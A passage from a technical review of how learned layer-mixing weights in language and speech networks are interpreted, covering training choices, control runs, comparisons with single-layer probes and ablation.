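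Both methods can also give credit to a layer that only cancels noise. Xiang, Mur and Diedrichsen (2025), in *Variance explained by different model components*, describe two predictors that explain 50% and 0% of the variance on their own but 100% together, so the shared part is −50%. The predictor that explains nothing alone has a unique share of 50% and a Shapley value of 25%. An analyst should therefore check how much a layer explains by itself before interpreting its share.

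The calculation can also require a lot of computing. A 12-layer network has 13 states and 8,192 possible subsets of them, and BERT-large has over 33 million subsets, so in practice Shapley values require a random sample of layer orderings. Lin, Naselaris and colleagues use the known order of the layers to reduce the number of comparisons. They also found that feeding all the layers into one large regression often does worse on new data than using fewer layers, which makes unique shares negative. Combining the predictions of separate regressions mostly avoided this. Some studies also report the shared part. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) puts the shared variance at about 22% in its comparison of language-model features with brain activity.

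The most informative option is to report all the weights that fit about equally well. The analyst first estimates how much the held-out loss varies by chance, for example by resampling the test data, and uses that variation as a margin. Then, for each layer, they fix its weight at a series of values, refit everything else each time, and record the range of values that keep the loss within the margin of the best. In the two-layer example, if the margin is 2% of the noise variance, layer 1's weight can range from 0.45 to 0.59 with independent noise and from 0.53 to 1 with correlated noise.

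The same procedure gives a range for the centre of gravity, which runs from 3 to 10 in the "sheep" network. The weights support a claim that one task sits deeper than another only if the first task's lowest plausible centre of gravity is above the second task's highest.

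## Training choices that change the weights

When many lists of weights fit the data about equally well, the training procedure determines which one the analyst gets. Even when one list clearly fits the data best, training may stop long before reaching it. The formula for how training changes each weight explains both problems.

### The gradient for a layer's weight

The adjustable numbers in a scalar mix are the softmax inputs a_0 to a_L, known as logits. Let g be the gradient of the loss (the training error) at the mixed vector m, so that moving m slightly in the direction of g raises the loss. Raising one logit increases that layer's weight and shrinks all the others, because the weights sum to one:

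∂s_l/∂a_l = s_l (1 − s_l), and ∂s_k/∂a_l = −s_k s_l for every other layer k.

If we multiply each of these changes by its layer's state, add them up and multiply by γ, we get the change in the mix. The gradient for the logit is therefore

∂Loss/∂a_l = γ s_l g·(h_l − Σ_k s_k h_k).

Training averages this gradient over a batch of tokens and moves the logit in the opposite direction. The bracket is the difference between the layer's state and the current weighted average, so a layer gains weight if adding more of it to the mix would lower the loss.

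With plain gradient descent, the logit of a layer with a small weight changes slowly, because its gradient contains the weight s_l as a factor. Suppose a mix has three layers and only the third would help. The gradient for the third layer's logit is about eleven times as large with equal weights as with weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Layers whose state vectors have large norms also tend to get larger gradients, unless the analyst has normalised the vectors. If all the layers are similar, every logit's gradient is close to zero and the logits stay near their starting values. Most analysts start with equal logits, so a flat profile may show only that the weights have hardly changed.

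Reinforcement learning has a formula of the same form. When a program chooses actions with softmax probabilities, the gradient for an action's logit is the action's probability times its value minus the average value, with the subtraction done first (*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, 2020). According to *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022), Mei and colleagues found in 2020 that such training converges slowly and is sensitive to the starting values, a problem known as the "gravity well".

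To see how the second problem arises, suppose three layers have weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and adding more of each would reduce the loss at rates of 1.0, 0.8 and 0. The weighted average rate is 0.58, so the logits change in proportion to 0.042, 0.132 and −0.174. The second layer's logit rises about three times as fast as the first's, although the first layer is more useful. The probe can make this worse by learning to read whichever layers dominate the mix, which makes those layers more useful to it.

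The optimiser also affects the learned weights. Adam, a very common one, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, which largely cancels the effects of small weights and long vectors. It also magnifies small but steady differences between similar layers, so it can give different weights to two layers that plain gradient descent would weight about equally. The same states could therefore produce a flat profile with one optimiser and a peaked profile with the other.

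### Learning rate and stopping time

With Adam, each step usually changes a logit by at most about the learning rate. Suppose only one of a network's 13 states carries the property. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, that state's logit can have risen by about 0.1 while the others have fallen by 0.1. This raises its weight from 0.077 to only 0.092, so a plot of the weights looks flat. At a learning rate of 0.01, 1,000 steps are enough to give that state nearly all the weight.

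Yang and colleagues measured how much the learning rate affected accuracy when they trained a mix and a small model on top of it to identify speakers:

| Network | 0.0001 (default) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 66.72 | 75.18 | 74.28 | failed |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 82.71 | 86.15 | 84.38 | failed |
| HuBERT Base | 67.37 | 70.09 | 81.01 | 81.42 |
| HuBERT Large | 86.94 | 90.33 | 86.94 | failed |

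The default learning rate lowered HuBERT Base's accuracy by 14 points. At that rate, the mix was only slightly better than the last layer alone, which reached 64.84%. Accuracies don't show how much the layer weights changed, and some of the gain from a better rate surely came from the model on top. Still, weights from a run 14 points below the accuracy it could have reached are poor evidence about HuBERT. For recognising what a speaker wants done, the default did about as well as 0.001 on three of the four networks, so a learning rate that suits one task may not suit another.

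Analysts often keep the default training settings even though these choices can change the weights. *An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions* (2024) uses the benchmark's defaults, including the learning rate, and then treats the learned weights as a guide to which layers hold significant information for each task.

Stopping time has a similar effect. Analysts usually keep the version of the probe that scored best on held-out data, but the score can level off while the weights are still changing. GridLoc's profiles also depended on training time. *EMO-SUPERB* (2024), a benchmark for recognising emotion in speech, takes its layer weights from the best-scoring version of each model and describes three of the five networks it plots as "emphasizing all layers". Such a profile could also arise because the weights stayed near their starting values, or because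 the benchmark adds up the weights from all its datasets, which can produce a flat total even if each dataset favours a different layer.

To rule out undertraining, an analyst can save the logits after every epoch and keep training until they stop changing. If the probe starts to overfit before then, the analyst can freeze it and train only the logits, or give the logits a higher learning rate.

### Penalties and layer dropout

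Some training recipes deliberately keep the weights close together. In ELMo, Peters and colleagues sometimes added a penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the squared logits, which is smallest when all the logits are zero and the weights are equal. At the end of training, the penalty and the data balance, so that

a_l = −(γ s_l / 2λ) g·(h_l − Σ_k s_k h_k),

where the right-hand side is again an average over tokens. If λ is 1 and the gradient from the data has a size of 0.1, the logit can be only 0.05 away from zero. In a three-layer mix, that raises a weight from 0.33 to 0.34. If λ is 0.001, the penalty has almost no effect until the logits are large.

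Peters and colleagues compared a nearly equal average of the layers, which they got with λ = 1, with learned weights, which they got with λ = 0.001. The lower setting scored 0.2 points higher on question answering, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and on labelling semantic roles. On named entities, which had a smaller training set, the choice made no clear difference. An analyst could therefore get a flat plot or a strongly peaked one, depending on λ, and the scores would differ too little to show which is right.

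Weight decay can have the same effect without the analyst noticing, because optimisers often apply it to every trainable parameter. The size of the effect depends on the learning rate, the decay coefficient and the number of training steps. Brink and colleagues trained their linear probe with a learning rate of 0.002 and a decay of 0.001, so each step shrank the parameters by two millionths of their value. Even the maximum of 100 epochs, about 27,000 steps on the Llama data, would have shrunk the logits by only 5%.

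Layer dropout discourages reliance on any single layer. Kondratyuk and Straka (2019), in *75 Languages, 1 Model*, introduced it for a multilingual BERT that labels parts of speech, word forms, dictionary forms and dependencies, with a separate mix for each of the four tasks. At every training step, they set each layer's logit to minus infinity with probability 0.1, which removes the layer from the mix for that step and divides its weight among the others in proportion to their weights. With 12 layers, at least one layer is missing in about 72% of steps.

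Layer dropout also changes which logits can move. Suppose three layers have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. When the first drops out, the second layer's weight rises to 0.90 for that step, and so does the factor s_l in its logit's gradient. Logits that had almost stopped changing can then move again, but only relative to those of the other remaining layers. In a mix of just two layers, the remaining layer always gets all the weight, so the logits get no gradient on steps when a layer is dropped.

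All four of Kondratyuk and Straka's tasks favoured the last three layers even with layer dropout, which makes the peak less likely to be an accident of training. The middle layers had very low weights, and the tasks on word forms and dictionary forms also used the first three layers. But they froze BERT only for the first of 80 epochs and then trained it along with the mix. The last layers could adapt to the four tasks, so their high weights don't show where the original network handled syntax. Kondratyuk and Straka nevertheless conclude that the most useful processing for multilingual syntax happens in the last three or four layers. This may be true of the trained network, but Tenney and colleagues found more weight in the middle layers of a frozen BERT.

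### The size of the probe

The weights also depend on what the probe can do with the mix. In *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of probe on the same frozen speech networks. For emotion recognition, the small probe averaged the mixed vectors over time and applied a linear classifier. It had about 14,000 parameters when used with the smaller networks. The large probe, a speaker-recognition model called ECAPA-TDNN, had 7.3 million parameters and could use the order of the sounds.

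One study plotted the weights learned with a small and a large probe for four networks with 13 states each. With the small probe, emotion recognition used only layers above the ninth, and in HuBERT and WavLM it relied on the last one. With the large probe, the weights spread out, and in Data2Vec most of the weight moved to the first two layers. When the task was to identify what a speaker wants, the main weight in HuBERT and WavLM moved from the last layer to around the ninth with the larger probe. The weighting toward low layers in speaker verification and high layers in speech recognition was more stable.

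Zaiem and colleagues then retrained each emotion probe with the layer weights fixed at the values learned with one probe or the other. The table gives the average accuracy over four networks.

| | Weights from the small probe | Weights from the large probe |
|---|---|---|
| Small probe | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Large probe | 68.6% | 73.4% |

They conclude that large probes make better use of features from several levels of the network, and the bottom row supports this. The top row matters more for localisation. When the small probe switched from its own weights to the other probe's, no network's accuracy changed by more than 0.1 points, so the small probe did no better with a mix taken from the top layers than with one spread over the whole network. Yet someone who saw only its original weights would have placed emotion in the top layers.

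The two probes differ in design as well as size, so size alone may not explain the shift. Also, if a large probe can itself infer emotion from simple features such as pitch, it may put large weights on the early layers that carry them. Those weights then show where the simple features are, even if the network recognises emotion much later.

A powerful probe can also learn shortcuts. Brink and colleagues found that a small neural network probe did slightly better than a linear probe on the original test data. On passages that contained the right answer in an unrelated context, however, its accuracy fell to 54%, close to chance, while the linear probe was still right 72% of the time. The neural network probe's layer weights may therefore indicate where to find a shortcut, such as whether a name appears twice.

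The weights can also depend on where a larger model receives the mix. Peters and colleagues fed ELMo's mix into the input of their task models and, in some cases, also into a later stage. The weights favored the first recurrent layer at the input but were fairly even at the later stage.

A layer can have a low weight because it interferes with a more useful layer in the sum, even though a probe could read it well by itself. Suppose one entry of the vector encodes pitch at layer 2 and word meaning at layer 9. The weighted sum adds the two together, and training may lower one layer's weight to keep the other readable. Shih and Harwath (2024), in *Interface Design for Self-Supervised Speech Models*, call this a collision. They replaced the weighted sum with small convolutional networks that combine neighbouring layers, and the average speech recognition error rate over 13 languages fell from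 35.1% to 33.9% for HuBERT Base and from 32.3% to 30.0% for HuBERT Large, which has twice as many layers. Keeping the weighted sum and enlarging the model on top by a similar number of parameters did not help (35.2% and 32.9%).

### Softmax and sparsemax

A softmax never gives a layer a weight of exactly zero, so some researchers use sparsemax instead. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold τ from every logit and sets negative results to zero:

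s_l = max(a_l − τ, 0),

where τ is the value that makes the weights sum to one. With logits of 0, 1 and 0, the softmax weights are 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, but the sparsemax weights are 0, 1 and 0. The same logits thus look like a mild preference in one plot and a precise location in the other.

The gradient also changes, becoming γ g·(h_l − h̄) for layers with nonzero weight, where h̄ is the plain average of those layers' states. It no longer includes the factor s_l, so a layer with a small weight can recover as quickly as any other. But a layer with zero weight gets no gradient and can return only if the other logits change enough to lower τ. If two layers are nearly redundant, chance differences early in training can permanently remove one of them.

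Brink and colleagues used sparsemax for their neural-network probe because, they report, such probes tend to learn diffuse weights with a softmax. The sparsity of the learned weights therefore comes partly from sparsemax itself, and is weak evidence that the model keeps the information in a few layers. Their linear probe used a softmax and still gave negligible weight to layers outside 10 to 24, so a softmax doesn't always produce a flat profile. They smoothed the published curves for clarity, which can hide sharp differences between neighbouring layers. The error bars on their F1 scores come from resampling the test set, so they don't show how much the weights would vary between training runs.

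### A parallel in architecture search

Researchers in neural architecture search, which automates the design of networks, have tested softmax weights more directly. In DARTS, each connection in a large trial network applies several candidate operations and adds up their outputs using softmax weights. After training, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest weight on each connection. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, asked whether those weights show which operations matter.

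In one test, the candidate operations on every connection were a convolution, which processes its input, and a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. The skip connection had the larger weight on 12 of 14 connections. The researchers then kept only one operation on a connection, trained the rest of the network until it settled, and measured the network's accuracy. On half of the connections, the network was more accurate with the convolution.

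Wang and colleagues instead removed each operation in turn, kept the one whose removal reduced accuracy most, and retrained briefly before moving to the next connection. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, this cut the final networks' average test error from 3.00% to 2.61%. Part of the improvement came from the retraining, since choosing by weight with the same retraining gave 2.85%. The difference was much larger in a test where one candidate operation produced random noise whatever its input. DARTS gave the noise the larger weight on some connections and ended with an error of 7.20%, compared with 2.64% for choosing by removal.

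They also trained trial networks with all weights fixed at equal values. Choosing operations by removal still worked, with an error of 2.87% in the main test. In some other tests, it gave better results than with learned weights. Learned weights were therefore often unnecessary for finding the useful operations.

Their Proposition 1 explains why skip connections win. It assumes that all the connections in a block are trying to estimate the same ideal output, m*. Let x be a connection's input and o(x) the result of the convolution. The weights that minimise the variance of the error are

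s_skip = (Var(o(x) − m*) − c) / Z, and s_conv = (Var(x − m*) − c) / Z,

where c is the covariance of the two errors and Z makes the weights sum to one. This is the same formula as for two redundant layers with noise. The candidate closer to m* gets the larger weight. The input x is already a mixture of earlier estimates, so it is usually closer to m* than the output of a single convolution. As the trial network improves, x gets closer still and the skip connection gains even more weight. Yet x is good only because earlier convolutions did their work, and a network made mostly of skip connections has few of them left.

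Some evidence supports the assumption of a shared target. Randomly swapping connections in a trained DARTS network reduced its accuracy only from 88% to 81%, whereas swapping layers in VGG, an older network without skip connections, reduced accuracy from 93% to 10%.

The argument carries over to a scalar mix where successive layers refine the same estimate. A late state is then like the input x in that it contains the earlier layers' work, so it can get a large weight even if its own layer added nothing. But the proposition assumes that both candidates have the same scale, which is often false for raw layer states. Layers can also hold different information, such as a word's identity and its role in the sentence, and then they have no shared target. The weights in DARTS also shape the network while it trains, unlike weights fitted to a frozen network. Wang and colleagues' results are a good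 reason to distrust inferring importance from weight, but they don't show how often that inference fails for layers.

### Control runs and planted features

An analyst needs to know how much of a profile would stay the same under different training choices. The first control is to repeat the fit with several random seeds, varying the probe's starting values, the data order and the starting logits. Suppose five runs give centres of gravity of 5.8, 6.1, 6.4, 7.0 and 7.2. Their average is 6.5, with a 95% interval of about 5.8 to 7.2, so there is little reason to place another task with a centre of 7.0 any deeper. The analyst should also plot each run separately, because sharp peaks at different layers can average out to a flat profile.

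The second control is to repeat the experiment at several learning rates, for example 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. If runs reach the same held-out loss with different weight profiles, the data do not determine the weights. If the profile gets sharper and the loss keeps falling as the learning rate goes up, the runs at lower rates had probably not finished training.

Next, the analyst fits the same mix to an untrained copy of the network, where differences in the length of the state vectors may already produce part of the pattern. The analyst needs to tune this fit as carefully as the one on the trained network, since a badly tuned control makes the trained network's result look better than it is.

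*Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Extra training on brain recordings at first seemed to improve a network's features by about 21 points on a 100-point scale, with one seed per data split and a fixed probe. The researchers then repeated the comparison with three seeds per split and searched the same 30 probe settings for every version of the network, including one trained for the same number of updates on noise. The large gain disappeared, although a smaller one remained possible.

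Shuffled labels test the probe and the data instead of the network. If the analyst assigns labels to tokens at random, the states contain nothing that predicts them on new data, and the probe can only memorise. When the property depends strongly on the word, as parts of speech do, it is better to give each word one random label and use it wherever the word occurs, so that the probe can succeed by recognising words. If the resulting profile resembles the one learned from the real labels, the real weights may only show where words are easy to recognise.

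The most direct control is to plant a feature at a known layer. The analyst assigns +1 or −1 to each token at random, adds that number times a fixed vector v to the state at, say, layer 5, and fits a mix to predict the number. If the analyst changes only the stored copy of layer 5, no other state contains the feature, so the weights should peak at layer 5. If they stay flat, the training settings are a likely cause. If the analyst instead makes the change while the network is running, later layers also receive the feature and may preserve it, as they would a property that layer 5 had written. A peak at layer 9 would then show that the method can be four layers off.

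Planting the feature at each layer in turn gives a calibration curve that maps the true layer to the fitted centre of gravity. If features planted anywhere from layer 3 to layer 8 all produce a centre near 7, a real property with a centre of 7 could have entered the network at any of those layers.

For the test to be fair, the planted feature should be about as hard to read as the real property, which the analyst can arrange by changing the length of v. If the other layers' states hardly vary in the direction of v, the probe can use larger parameters to read the feature even when layer 5 has a small weight, so raising the weight does little to reduce the training loss. Choosing a direction in which all the layers' states vary avoids this. Even then, a method can find every planted feature and still misplace a real property, because a planted feature appears at a single layer, while a real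 one may build up over many.

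## Comparing the weights with probes on single layers

Even when control runs show that a mix is stable, a layer with a large weight may be hard for a probe to read. To check for this, an analyst trains a separate probe on each layer, ranks the layers by probe score on held-out data, and compares this ranking with the ranking by weight.

### How the comparison works

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If there are n layers without ties and d_l is the difference between layer l's two ranks, it is

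ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_l d_l² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ is 1 if both rankings have the same order and −1 if one reverses the other. Suppose four layers have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and probes on them reach accuracies of 70%, 82%, 84% and 85%. Only the top two layers swap places, so ρ is 0.8, even though the largest weight is not on the layer with the most accurate probe. Ranks also ignore the size of the differences, so the gap between 84% and 85% counts as much as the gap between 70% and 82%.

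The comparison tests whether a property is easier to read from layers with higher weights, but it cannot test where the network writes or uses that property. In the "sheep" network, a mix with equal weights on layers 3 to 10 and zero weight elsewhere would agree completely with single-layer probes, but neither method would identify which layer writes the plural or which layer uses it.

### Rank correlations in speech models

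In *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) trained models on single layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT to recognise speech sounds, transcribe words and classify what a speaker wants. Across ten task-network pairs, the mean rank correlation with single-layer performance was 0.66 for the layer weights and 0.90 for a generic measure of word content that uses no task labels.

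That measure uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA). For each of about 7,000 spoken words, it takes the layer's state x and a vector y that has a 1 for the word's identity and 0 for each of the other 499 words in the sample. It then finds the projections that correlate most strongly,

v_1, w_1 = argmax corr(vᵀx, wᵀy),

and repeats the search for further projections that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The final score is an average of these correlations, with more weight on directions that account for more of the state. CCA has an exact solution, so it does not depend on a learning rate or stopping time, and multiplying all of a layer's states by a constant makes practically no difference to it.

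The gap between 0.66 and 0.90 is partly due to the choice of tasks, which all depend on what the speaker said and so favour a measure of word content. The mixes also followed the standard SUPERB recipe, which adds raw states, so differences in scale may have lowered the correlation for the weights. Even so, the weights had the advantage of being fitted to each task.

Single-layer scores can be misleading too. Speech recognition models built on layer 22 and on layer 24 of the large wav2vec 2.0 failed to train, although both layers had a decent CCA score of 0.6 for speech sounds. Pasad and colleagues tested only every other layer of the large networks to save computation.

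Yang and colleagues removed the problem of scale by normalising each layer before fitting the mix. They still found only modest agreement on most tasks:

| Task | Rank correlation of weights with single-layer performance |
|---|---|
| Speech enhancement (removing noise) | 0.71 |
| Speaker identification | 0.49 |
| Phoneme recognition | 0.39 |
| Emotion recognition | 0.37 |
| Voice conversion | −0.69 |

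Yang and colleagues plotted speaker identification results for two networks, the large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. In both, the layer with the largest weight was not the best-performing layer. Unlike performance, the weights did not change smoothly with depth. The researchers conclude that layer weights are unreliable for interpreting a network and recommend testing the layers one at a time.

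The probes covered only the odd-numbered layers, so the true best layer may be one that was skipped. The published p-values imply about 30 readings per task. Even if those readings were independent, the three correlations between 0.37 and 0.49 would be compatible with true values from near zero to about 0.7. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the range is probably wider. The table therefore supports the view that agreement is imperfect, but it does not support a ranking of these three tasks.

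### Why voice conversion gives a negative correlation

The negative correlation is too large to dismiss as noise. In this task, a model has to make a recording of any speaker sound like one target speaker while keeping the words. For each target, Yang and colleagues trained a model on 60 recordings of that person, then tested it on recordings of people who were not in its training data.

In training, the input and the output come from the same person. A layer that carries the speaker's voice therefore helps the model reproduce the recording, so training tends to give that layer weight in the mix. At test time, the same layer carries the wrong person's voice into the output. Yang and colleagues attribute the mix's poor performance to this leakage. The best single layers contain clear information about the words and little about the speaker.

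Training fits the weights to recordings of the target speaker, while the single-layer ranking uses scores on recordings of new speakers. A layer can be very useful on the training data and harmful on other data.

Detectors of computer-generated speech have a similar problem. Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026), in *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, trained detectors on different sets of four layers from a 24-layer speech network. On development data that resembled the training data, four poorly chosen sets had error rates of 0.20% to 0.39%, compared with 0.12% for the preferred set. On five datasets from other sources, the poorly chosen sets had average error rates of 8.7% to 25.3%, compared with 4.6% for the preferred set. Fitting a mix of layers to the training data would therefore have done little to reduce the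 weight on the poor layers.

### When a single layer beats the mix

A mix can match any single-layer probe by putting nearly all its weight on one layer, so with perfect training it should fit the training data at least as well. On test data, a single layer often does better. Pasad and colleagues found that using the best layer alone gave 4% to 9% fewer speech transcription errors than the full mix in three of their networks. Yang and colleagues found that the best layer beat the mix on voice conversion in every network they compared, and on speaker identification, emotion recognition or speech enhancement in some of them.

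Differences between training and test data explain the result for voice conversion. In other cases, the mix may have overfitted, or training may have stopped before it reached good weights. Choosing the best of 12 test scores also favours the single layer, because the highest score is partly due to chance. An analyst can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on one set of data and reporting its score on another.

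If a probe on one layer clearly outperforms the whole mix on held-out data, the weights are weak evidence about how easily the information can be read from each layer. The mix could have done as well by putting nearly all its weight on that layer, so training either failed to reach that solution or overfit the training data.

### Cases of agreement

The two methods agree better in a study of BERT and prosody. In *What Does BERT Learn About Prosody?*, Kakouros and O'Mahony (2023) asked whether BERT's states can predict, from the text alone, which words a speaker will stress. They used news broadcasts, telephone conversations and audiobooks. They trained the weights with a learning rate 200 times the classifier's, so that the weights could change quickly, and averaged the weights over five runs.

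For stress, most of the weight fell on layers 2 to 8, with a peak at layer 3. For parts of speech, it fell on layers 0 to 4. Single-layer accuracy followed a broadly similar pattern:

| Task and data | Best single layer | Its accuracy | Accuracy of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, news | 4 and 5 (tied) | 85.26% | 87.14% |
| Stress, conversations | 1 | 76.14% | 78.10% |
| Stress, audiobooks | 3 | 81.08% | 82.67% |
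| Parts of speech, news | 2 | 94.33% | 95.97% |
| Parts of speech, conversations | 1 | 94.67% | 97.94% |
| Parts of speech, audiobooks | 1 | 90.08% | 98.49% |

The agreement is only approximate. For stress in conversations, accuracy varied by less than one point between layers 0 and 8, so the order of those layers means little. The evidence is stronger for parts of speech, where accuracy fell steadily after the first few layers on all three datasets.

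The mix beat the best single layer every time, which suggests that the layers hold complementary information. But the gain of 8.4 points for parts of speech in audiobooks is suspiciously large. Kakouros and O'Mahony cite earlier work in which lower layers reached over 97% on this kind of task, so some of the single-layer probes may have been poorly trained.

In *Boosting Self-Supervised Embeddings for Speech Enhancement*, the weights correlated at 0.85 or more with the distance between a network's states for clean and noisy recordings. This agreement is less direct because the comparison did not involve task scores.

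A layer with a large distance responds strongly to noise. Such layers can help with removing noise, because the model on top has to predict which parts of the noisy sound to suppress, and a layer that doesn't respond to noise cannot help it find them. The paper, however, calls it counterintuitive that they get more weight in this task. When the researchers trained the speech network along with the task model, both the distances and the weights rose in the last few layers, which strengthens the link between them.

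The result fits the correlation of 0.71 that Yang and colleagues found for speech enhancement. But any two quantities that change steadily with depth will correlate strongly across layers, whether or not they are related. The same caution applies to *InsideSSL* (2026), which compared the accuracy of single-layer probes with entropy and curvature, two general measures of how complex a layer's states are. These measures had correlations of between 0.74 and 0.84 with accuracy on pitch and speaker identity.

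### Complementary and self-sufficient layers

The weights and the single-layer scores can rank layers differently even if both are correct. A single-layer probe does well when its layer holds everything the probe needs, whereas a layer's weight in a mix depends on what it adds to the other layers. Tenney and colleagues described their weights as showing which layers are most relevant "in combination", and Choenni and Shutova added a mix to their single-layer probes because those probes don't account for interactions between layers.

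Suppose the emotion in a recording is a number, the sum of two unrelated parts that each have a variance of 1. One part comes from the pitch and the other from the words. Layer 2 holds only the pitch part, layer 9 holds only the word part, and layer 6 holds their sum plus noise with a variance of 1.

| | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of a probe on this layer alone | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
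| Weight in the best mix | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

With γ = 2, the mix reproduces the emotion exactly, so its R² is 1. The layer with the best score gets no weight, and the rank correlation is −1. The centre of gravity is 5.5, next to the layer with no weight.

Refitting the mix without one layer shows whether complementarity explains a disagreement between the weights and the single-layer probes. Removing layer 6 doesn't lower the R², but removing layer 2 lowers it to 0.75 even with the best mix of the other two layers, so layer 2 contributes something they lack.

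Real networks have complementary layers too. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, adding a layer to the mix sometimes raised accuracy even though a probe on that layer alone did worse than a probe on the layer below. The paper infers that the layer lost some old information to make room for new. It also compared the part-of-speech errors of 26 single-layer probes, 13 on each of two BERT models. All 26 were right on 85% of the words. On the remaining 1,720 words, verbs kept getting easier to recognise over more layers than nouns did, while adjectives and adverbs got harder in the later layers, so the best layer for the task as a whole is not the best for every kind of word.

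The deepfake study also looked for complementary layers. In the main network, single-layer probes ranked layers 19, 6, 17 and 7 highest, followed by layer 11. A detector using only layers 6 and 19 had an average error rate of 4.53%, about the same as one using all four top layers (4.59%). Adding layer 11 raised the error to 4.80%, although layer 11 alone had scored nearly as well as layer 7. Beheshti and colleagues conclude that one middle and one late layer capture most of the signal. But all three figures come from a single random seed and lie within the normal variation between seeds, as does the result for another set of layers chosen from only one depth zone. The experiment is better evidence that several good layers can be redundant than that middle and late layers are complementary. The researchers also ranked the layers partly on the datasets they used for the final test, which may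 make the chosen layers look better than they are.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, found that a layer can predict a property well on its own without being needed in a classifier that combines many layers. They measured how a document in the prompt shifted a language model's states, and used the shift to predict whether the model had seen the document in training. Single layers varied widely in how well they predicted this. In one Qwen model, layers 6 and 21 were the best and layer 27 was worse than chance. Yet leaving any one layer out of the combined classifier changed its AUC (a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) by less than 0.007.

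### Weights computed for each input

Diatlova, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *VARAN*, designed a mix that rewards self-sufficient layers. Each layer of a speech network gets its own small classifier, and an attention module computes a new set of layer weights for every recording. The system combines the classifiers' predictions instead of the layers' states. If q_l is the weight of layer l for a given recording, the training loss is

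Σ_l q_l · Loss_l + β · KL(q ‖ p),

where Loss_l is the error of that layer's own classifier. The second term keeps the weights close to p, a distribution over layers that the researchers choose beforehand.

Because the first term averages separate losses, a layer gains weight only if its own classifier does well. In the emotion example, this would favour layer 6. If the weights could take any values, the loss would be smallest when q_l is proportional to p_l · exp(−Loss_l / β). With β = 0.05, the value used for speech recognition, a layer whose loss is 0.1 lower than another's gets about seven times as much weight, relative to p. These weights should therefore follow single-layer performance more closely than scalar-mix weights do, at least on the training data.

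VARAN transcribed speech more accurately than an ordinary weighted sum in all four networks when the researchers adapted them with a method that adds a small number of trainable parameters. In WavLM Large, VARAN's word error rate was 27.4%, compared with 32.3% for the weighted sum. VARAN changes both the classifiers and the weights, so this comparison does not show whether computing weights for each input caused the improvement.

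The published layer profiles show the chosen distribution p, not the weights that the system computed. They peak in the middle layers for emotion and at the last layer for speech recognition. Diatlova and colleagues picked p by testing which of a family of preset shapes worked best. The networks also changed during training, so the profiles are not evidence about where the original networks held the information.

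### How stable the single-layer ranking is

Comparing the weights with single-layer probes relies on the probes' ranking of layers, which also depends on the method. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, trained linear probes on every layer of ten language models to predict 58 properties of words, such as how common, concrete or pleasant they are. They took each word's state from the word alone, from a fixed question containing it, and from an average over 50 natural sentences. For words alone, probe scores peaked more sharply and in later layers. With context, scores varied less across layers, and much of the network stayed at 80% to 90% of the best layer's score.

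The scoring measure also affected which layers came out best. Tikhomirova and Wulff mainly used selectivity, which is the probe's R² minus the R² of a probe trained on shuffled labels. In the five models that read text in both directions, the last fifth of the layers contained 29.7% of the best layers by plain R² but only 7.4% by selectivity. In the five models that read from left to right, it contained less than 1% by either measure.

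Selectivity corrects for what a probe can achieve with meaningless labels, but it can be higher for a layer because probes overfit there. Probes trained on shuffled labels always had a negative R² on new data, as low as −0.58. Suppose one layer has an R² of 0.50 with real labels and −0.05 with shuffled ones, and another has 0.45 and −0.20. The first layer predicts the property better, but the second has the higher selectivity, 0.65 against 0.55. An analyst should therefore report both R² and selectivity, and check whether the weights agree with either.

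The order in which the properties peaked was more stable across models than the layer where any one of them peaked. Word frequency tended to peak in earlier layers, and emotional and sensory properties in later ones. With states averaged over sentences, the rank correlation between two models' orderings was above 0.3 for every pair, and above 0.7 for some pairs of the same type.

A single-layer ranking can also be robust to the choice of probe. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026), a linear probe and a small neural network probe both did best at recognising phonemes on the same layer at each of three stages of a speech network's training. That layer was layer 5 after 250,000 steps and layer 9 after 500,000 and 650,000. Because the best layer can change with training, an analyst has to fit the mix and the single-layer probes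 to the same saved version of the network.

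## Comparing the weights with ablation and patching

Mixing weights and single-layer probes both describe what a classifier can extract from a network's states. To find out what the network itself does with those states, an analyst has to change something and measure the effect. Different changes test different claims:

| What the analyst changes | What the analyst measures | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
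| One layer's term in the mix | The probe's prediction | The fitted probe relies on that layer |
| The property, in one layer's state, while the network runs | The network's output | Later layers use the property from that state |
| One layer's update, swapped for the update from a paired input | The network's output | That layer writes the property |

In the "sheep" network, the three changes identify different layers. If the mix gives equal weight to layers 3 to 10, removing any one of them reduces the probe's signal by an eighth. Erasing the plural at "sheep" after any of layers 3 to 7 changes the network's choice of verb, because layer 8 copies the plural from the state after layer 7. Replacing a layer's update at "sheep" with the corresponding update from "that sheep near the river" changes the verb only if the replacement is made at layer 3.

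### Removing a layer from the mix

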